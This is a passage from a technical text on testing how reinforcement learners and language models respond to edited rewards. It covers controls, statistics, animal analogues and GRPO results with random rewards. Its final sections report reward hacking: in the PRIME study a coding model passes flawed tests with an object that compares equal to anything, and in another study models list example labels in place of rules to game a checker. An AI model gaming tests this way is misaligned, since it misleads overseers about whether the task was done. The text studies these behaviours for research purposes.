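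The update itself also needs checking. In the study's seven later training runs, the learner copied a teacher's moves, and bad outcomes only made it copy them less strongly. All 1,400 logged ratios of the actual loss to the unweighted loss were positive, ranging from 0.25 to 1.25. The study's records, however, described an update that made actions less likely after bad outcomes, so a prediction based on them would have been wrong. Recording updates also helps because software settings can alter them. In Bates and colleagues' software, a shared gradient limit changed how strongly the policy responded to a shift.

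Finally, the software may carry out a different action from the one the policy chose. In one Connect Four position, the model kept proposing a column that was already full. After three attempts, the software played a different column and missed an immediate win. An experimenter who recorded only the executed moves would attribute the software's choice to the policy.

### Varying the edit and waiting for a response

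The experimenter should try scales above and below 1 and shifts in both directions, each in several sizes, because a single edit can miss an effect. In the two-option example, lowering the rewards by enough made the learner switch, but raising them never did. The edits should also start at different points within the episode and over the course of training.

The edit should usually stay in place once it has begun. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, analyse a network that learns a bandit problem from the rewards in its input while its weights stay fixed. In the simplest case, its preference for an action after t rounds is

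(c/t) × the sum of (reward − λ) over all past uses of that action

where c and λ are constants. Raising a single reward by 1 in round 10 raises the preference by c/10 in the next round, but only by c/100 after 100 rounds if the later choices stay the same. Raising every reward by 1 from round 10 onward has a lasting effect. It adds c times the share of rounds in which the network has used the action since the edit, so it strengthens the preference for whichever actions the network uses most.

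The length of the follow-up can reverse the result. Starting from one checkpoint in a simulated robot task, Wu and colleagues trained copies with three different rewards. After 50 more updates, the same reward came out ahead in every repetition, but after 200, a different one did every time. These rewards differed by more than scale and shift, but the same problem could affect an affine edit. The experimenter should therefore measure behaviour repeatedly instead of once at the end.

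### Comparing behaviour

Once the copies take different actions, they visit different states, which makes their actions hard to compare directly. A better method is to save a set of states beforehand and calculate each copy's action probabilities in all of them. If the policy has a memory, the set should contain whole histories instead of single states. If the policy also observes rewards, each history needs a second version with the same states and actions but edited rewards.

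The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of saved states in which both copies have the same most likely action. The total variation distance is more sensitive. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, use it to measure the change from policy π to policy π′ in a state s:

W = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

The sum runs over all actions. W is the amount of probability that moves between actions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can compare more than two policies at once.

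These measures can give very different values for the same change, so each needs its own threshold. The earlier learner with an entropy bonus picked the better of two actions 73% of the time before its rewards doubled and 88% afterwards. Action agreement is 100%, because the most likely action is the same. The total variation distance is 0.15 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.026, although both have a maximum of 1.

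Task success is a poor substitute for any of them, because an edit could move a learner from one good strategy to another without changing its success rate. Avery and colleagues trained groups of eleven agents on Atari games. Within each group, the agents differed only in incidental features of training, such as the random seed. After 10 million frames, agents trained with DQN could play well and still choose different actions in the same states. Agents trained with Rainbow, a later variant of DQN, played well and acted alike.

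Success scores can also hide changes when they reach a ceiling. In Wu and colleagues' ball-balancing task, all three training schedules in the main comparison reached the maximum score of 499 in every run. Averages over several runs can hide changes too, so the experimenter should report each run separately. In seven training runs of *LocusRL*, the extra reward changed the win rate by between −17.2 and +16.7 percentage points, but the average change was only −0.24 points.

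Comparing parameters can reveal a response that actions do not show. Doubling the rewards in the two-option example changes the learner's estimates but not its choices. But parameters can change without affecting behaviour. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, trained networks to guide a mouse to cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. After the networks had learned a nearly perfect policy, an estimate of their internal complexity kept falling while their behaviour hardly changed. Identical parameters also do not prove that the learner does not depend on reward, because an affine edit to a whole GRPO group cancels before it reaches the parameters.

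### Separating the response from ordinary drift

A deep learner's policy changes constantly, even when the reward is not edited. Schaul and colleagues found that a typical DQN learner on Atari changes its preferred action in about 10% of states after a single update. They had asked over 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update.

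*Policy churn* is the rapid change in a policy's chosen actions during training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) attributes it to the fact that training on a small batch of experience also changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch. Once an edit has changed a single action, the two copies train on different experience, and churn can then make them act differently even in states where the reward edit makes no difference.

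To measure how far unedited copies drift apart, the experimenter trains several with different random seeds. Suppose that after 100 updates they rank different actions highest in 12% of the saved states. If edited and unedited copies, also with different seeds, differ in 13%, the edit has had little visible effect. Using the same seed for an edited and an unedited copy is most useful for detecting the first response to the edit, before their experiences diverge.

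### Controls

Finding no change is informative only if the test could have detected one. The experimenter therefore needs to run the same procedure on a positive control, a system known to depend on reward. If the positive control does not respond, the experimenter cannot conclude anything from a lack of change in the tested system.

The control should receive reward by the same route as the system under test. A network that reads rewards as inputs can respond at the next step, so testing it doesn't establish that the follow-up is long enough for a learner that updates between episodes. An edit that makes a different action best, such as the shift of +2 in the three-step example, also helps. Reversing the reward produces a larger response. In *LocusRL*, reversing an extra reward lowered the share of games won from 46.7% to 2.8%. A response this large establishes only that the test can detect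 large effects, so the experimenter should also test a learner that depends weakly on reward.

A frozen policy that observes only the state is a good negative control because changing the reward alone cannot affect its behavior. If it behaves differently after the edit, even with the same random numbers, the edit has also changed the observations or the environment.

An experiment that compares rewards differing in both scale and other ways needs a separate control for scale. In their robot task, Wu and colleagues found that starting with an easier reward and switching to the final one gave an average peak success score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for using the final reward throughout. To test whether scale alone explained the difference, they rescaled the final reward to match the easier one, which raised the score only to 0.235. They conclude that scale matters but does not explain the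 whole improvement. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because each average comes from eight runs and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.07 to 0.43 for the rescaled reward and 0.23 to 0.53 for the switch).

### Faults that give the wrong result

The test gives a false pass when it shows no change in a system that depends on reward, and a false failure when behaviour changes in a system that does not use the delivered reward.

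| Fault | Wrong result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is too small | False pass | Increase it until the positive control responds |
| One action is far better than the rest | False pass | Include states where the best actions have similar values |
| Clipping removes the edit | False pass | Record the reward after clipping |
| The follow-up ends before the next update | False pass | Continue through several updates |
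| The edited reward appears in the observations | False failure | Keep the displayed score unchanged |
| The software ends episodes at a certain total reward | False failure | Base the end on steps or events |
| The copies drift apart by chance | False failure | Compare them with unedited copies |

The gap between action values affects whether a learner changes its choice after a reward edit, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose option A pays 1.0 and option B pays −0.5, and the greedy learner from the two-option example has learned both values. After a shift of −1, its estimate for A falls towards 0 but never drops below −0.5, so it never tries B. In the original example, where B paid 0.8, it switched after three choices. Schaul and colleagues also found less churn in learners with larger gaps between action values.

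A change in episode length can come from the software's stopping rule or from the controller's response to reward. If the software stops an episode when the total reward reaches 100, doubling the rewards can halve the episode's length, even for a controller that ignores them. But if a positive shift leads a learner to delay reaching the goal, the longer episodes are a response to reward.

### When no difference counts as invariance

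A non-significant difference is not evidence of invariance. Wu and colleagues' scores of 0.389 and 0.215 differ by 0.174, with a p-value of 0.305. If the two training schedules were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. But the eight pairs of runs give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.18 to 0.53, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with one more than twice the baseline score.

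An equivalence test requires evidence for invariance instead of assuming it. The experimenter chooses a margin before the experiment, which is the largest change considered too small to matter. The result supports invariance only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

With a margin of ±0.05 and runs as variable as those of Wu and colleagues, this would take about 200 pairs of runs, even if the average difference were exactly zero. For a distance between policies, which cannot be negative, the experimenter would test whether the distance beyond ordinary drift stays below the upper end of the margin.

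The purpose of the test should determine the margin. For a robot working near people, a change in 1% of its actions might matter, while a larger change could be acceptable for a game-playing program. The weak positive control should produce a response clearly larger than the margin. Setting the margin equal to the ordinary drift would be a mistake, because the most erratic learners would then pass most easily.

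If the experimenter finds no changes in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of change is about 1%. If each trial has a probability p of showing a change, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.01.

The 300 trials must be independent, but decisions within one episode are not. If the 300 decisions come from ten episodes, and each episode changes either throughout or not at all, there are only ten independent trials and the upper bound is 26%. In the first batch of games in *LocusRL*, for example, one type of learner won 75 of 180 games and another won 65, but the ten games behind the difference all repeated the same pair of move sequences. For conclusions about a learning method, the independent trials are separate training runs, so playing more games with the same trained learner adds none.

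### Different edits, different effect sizes

The size of a response does not directly measure how much a system relies on reward. Xie showed this with simulated choosers whose reliance on reward was set in advance. In the main task, each one makes 200 choices among four options whose average payoffs drift over time. It picks at random a tenth of the time. Otherwise, it combines its estimates of the payoffs with a tendency to repeat or avoid its last choice, using a weight that ranges from 0 (only the tendency) to 1 (only the estimates).

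Xie then edited the rewards in the recorded histories without changing the choices, and calculated how much less probable the next recorded choice became under the chooser's own rule. The results are in nats, which are natural-log units. A loss of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.

At a weight of 1, giving each chooser the rewards of another had an effect of 2.060 nats per choice, making the recorded choices about 7.8 times less probable. Replacing every reward with 50 had an effect of 1.043 nats per choice, making them about 2.8 times less probable. The rule and its reliance on reward were the same in both cases, and the rule could process both sets of edited rewards normally. Neither edit was affine, but the difference between their effects shows that any effect size should be interpreted together with the edit that produced it.

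Xie also trained neural networks to predict the choices and edited their inputs. For a recurrent network, deleting the rewards had slightly less effect than swapping them between choosers (0.470 nats against 0.502). For a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, deletion had more than twice the effect of swapping (0.220 nats against 0.094). At a weight of 0, where the choosers ignored rewards, deletion still had an effect of 0.257 nats on the transformer. Deleting rewards also shifts the positions of the remaining items in the input, which may explain this misleading result.

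Testing the networks could also make reward seem less important than it was. On new choosers with a weight of 1, swapping rewards had an effect of 2.067 nats on the true rule but only 0.194 on a fine-tuned LLaMA language model. Yet this model predicted the original choices nearly as well as the true rule, with an average loss of 0.392 nats against 0.356 (random guessing gives 1.386). Even a version trained without rewards reached 0.475, because past choices carry information about past rewards. Testing a network trained to imitate a controller therefore cannot replace testing the controller itself.

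Xie's experiment kept the recorded choices fixed, so it measured only the effect on the next choice. In a live test, a changed choice leads to different rewards, which can change later choices.

### Estimating the effect of a very small edit

It is also possible to estimate the response to a tiny edit without making one. Elliott and colleagues use susceptibilities, which measure how quickly some property of a network starts to change when its task changes. They sample many settings of the parameters close to those of a trained network, favouring settings with high returns. For a reward edit, their formula for the susceptibility of a property O becomes

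χ = Cov(O, E[ρ₀ + γρ₁ + γ²ρ₂ + …])

Here ρₜ is the reward that the edit adds at step t, and E is the average over episodes. O could be the probability of an action. Cov is the covariance across the sampled settings, which is positive if O tends to be higher in settings where the edit adds more reward. All the samples come from the unedited task, so the experimenter can use them to estimate the effects of many edits.

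For affine edits, the formula agrees with the results for ideal maximisers that also value randomness. A shift adds the same total to every setting if all episodes have the same length, so the covariance is zero, but it is generally nonzero if the policy affects episode length. A small increase in scale adds an amount proportional to the return. The susceptibility of the return is then its variance across the samples, which is positive unless all the samples have the same return. Scaling up the reward therefore favours settings with higher returns, much like lowering the temperature of a learner with an entropy bonus.

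Elliott and colleagues did not test these predictions, because their experiments changed only the starting positions of the mouse and the cheese. In those experiments, susceptibilities helped to identify positions that mattered for learning. One small group of positions had susceptibilities that stood out early in training. When the researchers removed this group, the share of runs that learned to find the cheese anywhere in the grid fell from 91% to 67%. When they instead removed a comparable group that had not stood out, the share was 89%.

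The method has important limits. Its theory assumes that the best policies always earn the maximum return, which rules out most environments with random outcomes. The sampling is only a model of how real learners change during training. A susceptibility describes the response to very small edits, but some learners respond only to edits above a certain size. In the two-option example, a shift of −0.1 never makes the learner switch but a shift of −0.3 does, so a susceptibility of zero would not rule out a response to the larger edit.

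## Reversing, shuffling, randomising and removing the reward

Scaling and shifting preserve the order of the rewards, so a learner can adapt fully to an affine edit and still end up choosing the same actions. An edit that changes the order makes different actions best, so a learner that depends on reward and keeps exploring should change its behaviour permanently.

### Edits that change which action is best

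Reversal multiplies every reward by −1, or swaps 1 and 0 if those are the only possible rewards. Shuffling randomly reassigns the rewards a learner has earned among its steps or answers, so the set of rewards stays the same but each reward no longer depends on the step or answer it is assigned to. Randomising replaces each reward with a new random value, such as the result of a coin toss. Removal replaces every reward with the same number, usually 0.

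The greedy learner from the two-option example has settled on option A (1.0) over option B (0.8). After a reversal, A gives a reward of −1.0 and B would give −0.8. The estimate for A falls to 0.8 and then 0.62, so the learner tries B. Both estimates then fall until A's drops below −0.8. B's never falls that far, so from then on the learner always chooses B. After a shift of −1, the same learner switched between the options before returning to A.

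Removing the reward at first has the same effect as that shift, because A gives a reward of 0 in both cases and the learner again tries B after three choices. But B now gives 0 too, so both estimates shrink towards 0 and the learner never stops alternating between A and B. Shuffling changes nothing at first, because it has an effect only when rewards vary, and this learner has been choosing only A and receiving 1.0 each time.

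GRPO cancels an affine edit to a whole group of answers, but reversal turns each advantage Aᵢ into −Aᵢ, so the update favours the wrong answers. The effect of a shuffle is less predictable. If two of four answers are correct, there are six equally likely ways to assign the two rewards of 1. One leaves the update unchanged, one reverses it, and the other four reward one correct and one incorrect answer, which favours neither kind.

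Random rewards also give updates with no consistent direction, but the updates are not small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that if each reward is a fair coin toss, an answer's advantage is symmetric around zero, and its average size in a group of G answers is

(2 / (G · 2ᴳ)) × the sum over K from 1 to G − 1 of C(G, K) · √(K(G − K))

Here K is the number of rewarded answers and C(G, K) is the number of ways to choose them. For a group of eight, the value is 0.93, compared with 1 when a grader marks exactly half the answers correct.

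Removing the reward makes all the advantages 0, so the learner has nothing to learn from and the policy stays as it is. An experimenter who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the learner did not depend on reward.

The responses in the table are predicted from the update rules, not measured. The predictions assume that the edit stays in place, that the learners keep learning and exploring, that they cannot affect episode length, and that the objective has no other terms, such as an entropy bonus.

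| Edit | Frozen policy that observes only the state | Q-learning | GRPO | Signature-based learner without reward input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scale or shift | No change | Temporary change at most | No change if the edit covers whole groups | No change |
| Reversal | No change | Comes to prefer what used to be the worst option | Makes low-scoring answers more likely | No change |
| Shuffling | No change | Loses its preference if its rewards varied | Drifts without a consistent direction | No change |
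| Randomising | No change | Loses its preference | Drifts without a consistent direction | No change |
| Removal | No change | Loses its preference | Stops learning and keeps its current policy | No change |

A learner that doesn't explore may not respond to reversed rewards. Suppose a greedy learner has settled on an option with a reward of −0.8 over one with a reward of −1.0. Reversal changes these rewards to 0.8 and 1.0. The learner's estimate for its current option rises, so it never discovers that the other is now better. Similarly, if a GRPO learner answers every training question correctly, all the rewards in each group are equal, so reversing or shuffling them leaves every advantage at 0.

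Only an edit to the target path separates the frozen policy from the signature-based learner.

### Rats, pellets and changed outcomes

Psychologists edited rewards before anyone built artificial learners. Crespi (1942), in *Quantitative Variation of Incentive and Performance in the White Rat*, trained rats to run along an alley for food. Some found 1 pellet at the end, some 16 and some 256. Crespi then switched them all to 16. Rats used to 256 soon ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16, and rats used to 1 ran faster. Later experimenters reproduced the slowing more reliably than the speeding up.

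This edit changed only the size of the reward, and running to the food was still the best thing to do. Effort may explain part of the response, because the rats had to run just as far for less food. But effort cannot explain why rats given the same 16 pellets ran at different speeds, so their earlier rewards must have mattered too. Recording only whether the rats reached the food would have missed the effect.

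Outcome devaluation makes a reward worthless without letting the animal discover this through the trained action. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever and made some rats ill after eating the first kind and others ill after eating the second, until the rats refused the food that had been paired with illness. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to refuse the free ones.

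The final test had to be run without food, because if pressing had still produced the unpleasant pellets, the rats could have learned to stop by trial and error. Without the pellets, a difference between the groups has to come from the rats already knowing which food the lever produced and that they no longer wanted it.

Q-learning would not show this difference. It stores one number for pressing the lever, and nothing that happens away from the lever changes that number. Both groups would press equally at first, then stop at the same rate because their presses went unrewarded. A learner can therefore acquire all its behaviour from reward and still be completely insensitive to devaluation.

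Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used a related design with people in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose state 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which gives a reward of 10, while state 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which gives a reward of 1. People who have learned this prefer to start in state 1. The experimenters then let them start only from states 3 and 4, and change either the rewards or the transitions. In reward revaluation, the rewards at 5 and 6 are swapped. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Either change makes state 2 the better start, although nobody has revisited states 1 or 2.

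| What the learner stores | After reward revaluation | After transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each state or action | Still prefers state 1 | Still prefers state 1 |
| Which states usually follow each state, and what each one pays | Switches to state 2 | Still prefers state 1 |
| The individual steps and payments, for planning | Switches to state 2 | Switches to state 2 |

The middle row describes the successor representation, which resembles the S-function of a signature-based learner. Both go out of date when the transitions change. People changed their preferences after changes to either rewards or transitions, but more after changes to rewards. This suggests that they combined stored predictions of later states with some planning or replay. The same reward change can therefore alter behaviour immediately, after further experience or not at all, depending on what the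 learner stores.

### How habit can look like independence

Practice can remove sensitivity to devaluation. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 rewards, but not if they had earned 500. The longer training had turned pressing into a habit, a response that the situation triggers whatever the outcome is currently worth. A habit would not change during a brief reward-edit test, even though reward produced it.

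Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an artificial version. Their agent has a simple policy π₀ and a more capable policy π that can override it. Training maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where R is the reward, L(π₀) measures the complexity of the simple policy, L(π | π₀) measures how far the capable policy departs from it, and λ is the weight of both costs. In one task, a cue told the agent which of two goals to walk to, and one goal came up more often than the other. The trained agent reached either goal. When the researchers disabled the capable policy, the agent ignored the cue and always walked to the more frequent goal.

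Both policies learned from the same reward, so the simple one also depended on it during training. As with an entropy bonus, scaling the reward during training could shift the balance between the two, because halving the rewards doubles the penalty for departing from the habit relative to those rewards.

If the system is still learning, a longer test can distinguish habit from independence of reward. After a reversal, a habitual learner repeats the old action at first but eventually changes as it receives the new reward, whereas a controller that does not use reward keeps repeating the old action.

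### Influence without benefit

A strong response to reward does not show that the reward helps. In all three conditions of the Connect Four experiment in *LocusRL*, a small neural network received a reward for the result of each game. In two of them it also received a reward for individual moves, with its original sign in one and the opposite sign in the other. Each training run had 100 updates of 200 games, and for each seed, all three conditions started from the same weights. The table shows the number of games won out of 60.

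| Training seed | Result only | Extra reward | Reversed extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 103 of 180 (57.2%) | 84 of 180 (46.7%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |

Reversing the extra reward lowered the learner's performance by about 44 percentage points, so the reward clearly influenced it. Yet the learner did no better with the original extra reward than with none, possibly because the scoring rule could reward a move as a block even if the opponent could still win on the next turn.

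Removing the extra reward changed the win rate only modestly, but reversing it shows that the learner used it more than that change suggests. The size of the reversal's effect is hard to interpret because the learners visited different positions, and the extra reward was nonzero in 44% of training samples with the reversed sign, compared with 31% with the original. There were also only three seeds, and even when all three agree, an exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.25.

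### The same rewards without control

Random rewards usually differ from the originals in amount and timing, as well as in what they depend on. A yoked design removes the differences in amount and timing by giving one learner the rewards that another has earned. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) took the idea from an experiment by Seligman and Maier (1967), in which pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel, but its partner's panel did nothing. A day later, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to do this as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not.

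Schulz used pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game. One copy in each pair received a reward with probability 0.9 after that sequence and 0.1 after any other. The other, "yoked" copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for answering B first. Over 64 updates in each of eight pairs, the copies with control over the reward gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the yoked copies in only 634. The yoked copies mostly learned to answer A twice, which avoided the penalty.

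Schulz then kept only the weights and trained every copy on a new version of the game with different answer words. In all eight pairs, the copy that had previously had control improved faster than its yoked twin. The average gain in expected reward, net of the cost, was 0.040 larger for the copies that had had control (95% interval 0.028 to 0.052). On two of the four new target sequences, these copies started behind their twins but overtook them within four updates. Copies that had trained without any reward learning improved about as fast as the yoked copies, so the difference arose mostly because control helped, not because yoking did harm.

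The copies had practised different answers, which might explain the result. A second experiment ruled this out by training both copies of each pair on the same prewritten answers, with the same number of rewards. Only the link between answers and rewards differed. The copies whose rewards depended on the answers again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs, with an average advantage of 8.7 percentage points in the probability of the correct sequence. They also started that task 2.9 points ahead, which may have helped them improve faster.

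Comparing the copies' answers just before the new task would not have shown which one would learn faster. An experimenter can look for such effects by briefly training the edited and unedited copies on a new task. Schulz trained only part of the weights of two small models on very simple games, so it is unknown whether these effects occur in large models.

### Random rewards that improved a language model

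The wrong reward ruined performance in *LocusRL*, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a case where it helped. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The table shows how much its accuracy rose with each reward.

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
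|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss succeeds | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed answer of any kind | 13.8 |

When no answer earned a reward, the model did not change, as the GRPO formula predicts. Training therefore depended on rewards that varied within a group, even though accuracy depended surprisingly little on which answers earned them. The "wrong answer" reward is not a true reversal, because it rewards particular mistakes that may be close to the right answer rather than every incorrect answer.

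Random and correct rewards both raised accuracy, but they pushed the model towards different ways of solving problems. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. After 150 updates, that share had risen to 82% with random rewards and fallen to 47% with correct ones.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthened a useful habit the model already had, writing code in its answers. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than its answers without code. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

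In the 2026 revision of the paper, clipping explains how random rewards can favour one habit over another. GRPO can take several steps on the same batch of answers, and it limits how far each token's probability may move from its old value, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times that value. Above the upper limit, GRPO ignores updates that would raise the probability further, but not those that would lower it. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse. With random rewards, the remaining updates therefore push the probability back towards the allowed range.

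*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this balance fails for likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both clipping limits, 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect and the net push is upward. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

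Oertell, Zhan and colleagues support the view that the algorithm matters. Under random rewards, every policy has the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. They found that RLOO and REBEL, which follow this gradient closely, left the model's performance flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple problem with two equally good levers, GRPO drifted towards whichever lever it had favoured at the start.

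Chen and colleagues, by contrast, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn anything from it. They argue that clipping mainly makes the outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to contamination, as the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were 0%. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave unstable results and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

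This is good evidence that contamination inflated the original gains. It also fits the small effects that Shao and colleagues saw on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models' training data, where their weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. It is weaker evidence against the idea that skill also matters, because the fresh problems were long calculations, which may not call on the same skills as MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can be good at a task without having seen the test, and identifies puzzle sets where this appears to be true.

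The starting score is also in dispute. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that, before training, the model did much better without the usual chat formatting, so some of the apparent gain was adaptation to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared starting scores in several papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt affected what the model learned even when the reward carried no information. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as still open, since the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

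A similar effect can occur when the reward is part of the prompt and the weights stay fixed. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B did worse with false reward messages than with real ones, but still better than with no reward messages. The paper attributes this to hard questions, where the model is usually wrong and being told it has failed can prompt it to think again, even if the message isn't based on whether its answer was right.

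These results mean that a rise in score under random rewards in a reward-edit test does not show that the learner ignores reward, or that it has learned from the content of the reward. The experimenter needs several seeds, a run with constant rewards for comparison, and test problems the model has not seen.

### Switching the reward without telling the model

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), changed the reward partway through training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct to write programs, with a reward equal to the share of tests each program passed. The tests had three deliberate weaknesses. One let a program pass without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these flawed tests but less than 0.1 on a complete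 set.

By about step 180, 40% of the model's programs were hacks. The researchers copied the model at this point and continued training under seven reward schedules, without telling it about any change. Three schedules each left only one weakness open, and a fourth closed them all. The fifth gave random rewards between 0 and 1, and the sixth used the complete tests. The seventh used the complete tests for 80 steps and then returned to the original flawed ones.

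When only one weakness remained, the model shifted to exploiting it. After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of its programs did so, depending on the weakness, and these accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. This is stronger evidence of reward dependence than a general change in behaviour would be, because reward dependence predicts which hack the model should adopt after each edit.

Under the complete tests, which reward what the designers intended, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When the flawed tests returned, hacking climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training run. This fast return suggested that the model could still find hacks, as did its answers to the researchers' questions about its solutions and their grading. The low rate under the complete tests therefore did not show that the new reward had erased the effects of the old one.

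Comparing 22 steps with 164 probably overstates how much of the speed came from earlier hacking. The original run started from a model with no practice on these problems, while the returning model had already trained for about 260 steps. A fairer comparison would train a fresh copy on the complete tests for the same number of steps before switching it to the flawed ones. If that copy also began to hack quickly, general practice would explain much of the rebound.

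Random rewards also reduced hacking, to between 4% and 7%. If random rewards strengthened whatever a model already did often, a model that hacked 40% of the time should have kept hacking. The decline suggests that the effect in *Spurious Rewards* depends on the behaviour, the model or the training settings. It also complicates the use of random rewards as a test, because hacking declined both when the reward penalised it and when the reward was unrelated to it.

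## What the result says about where the task is specified

Suppose a controller acts exactly as before after an experimenter edits its reward. It is tempting to draw a conclusion about safety in three steps:

1. The controller's actions did not change, so the reward does not drive them.
2. Since the reward does not drive its actions, the controller cannot exploit a fault in the reward.
3. Since it cannot exploit a faulty reward, a badly specified task cannot lead it astray.

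All three inferences can fail. A language model trained with GRPO is a counterexample to the first, because it learns everything from reward but is unaffected by any affine edit that covers whole groups.

### Why an affine edit does not imitate a faulty reward

A controller exploits a faulty reward when it earns more while doing the task worse. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, say that a change from policy π to policy π′ is reward hacking if

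J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_R\*(π′) < J_R\*(π)

R is the delivered reward, R\* is the reward that would score the task as its designers intend, and J is the expected return under each. The definition builds on Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), who call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Klassen's bicycle is an example, because it could earn more reward by riding back and forth than by reaching the goal.

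In a continuing task, an affine edit preserves the ranking of all policies, so if π′ earns more than π before the edit, it also earns more afterwards. The edited reward therefore has exactly the same faults as the original, and a sound reward stays sound. An experimenter who compares behaviour under the two has not exposed the controller to a new fault at all. (Where the controller can end the episode, a shift can introduce one, as when +2 per step made wandering better than reaching the goal.)

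To learn how a controller responds to a faulty reward, the experimenter has to reward something the designers don't want. Beigi and colleagues did this by leaving one weakness open in their tests, and the model shifted to exploiting it.

### Faults that outlast the reward

A controller that no longer uses reward may already have learned an exploit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies language models that had to infer a logical rule from examples. The automatic checker tested only whether the answers for the given examples were right. After training, the models stopped producing general rules and listed each example's label instead. If the developers froze such a model, it would pass every reward-edit test and keep listing labels.

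The second inference is partly right. If a broken sensor starts delivering +10 reward whenever a robot stands in a certain corner, a robot that is still learning may discover this and stay there. A frozen policy that does not observe reward will not respond to the fault. Independence from reward therefore protects against faults that appear after training, but not against those present during it.

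### Where the specification goes instead

If the current reward doesn't determine which behaviour counts as doing the task, something else must, and that can also be wrong.

For a signature-based learner, the target specifies the task. Suppose a welding robot has to follow a seam, and its cost function depends only on the signature of its path. The signature ignores where a path starts, so if someone mounts the part 10 centimetres to the left, the robot can trace a perfect copy of the seam beside the real one at zero cost. If a designer enters the target in feet and the software reads the numbers as metres, the weld comes out about 3.3 times too large. Editing the reward would not reveal either mistake.

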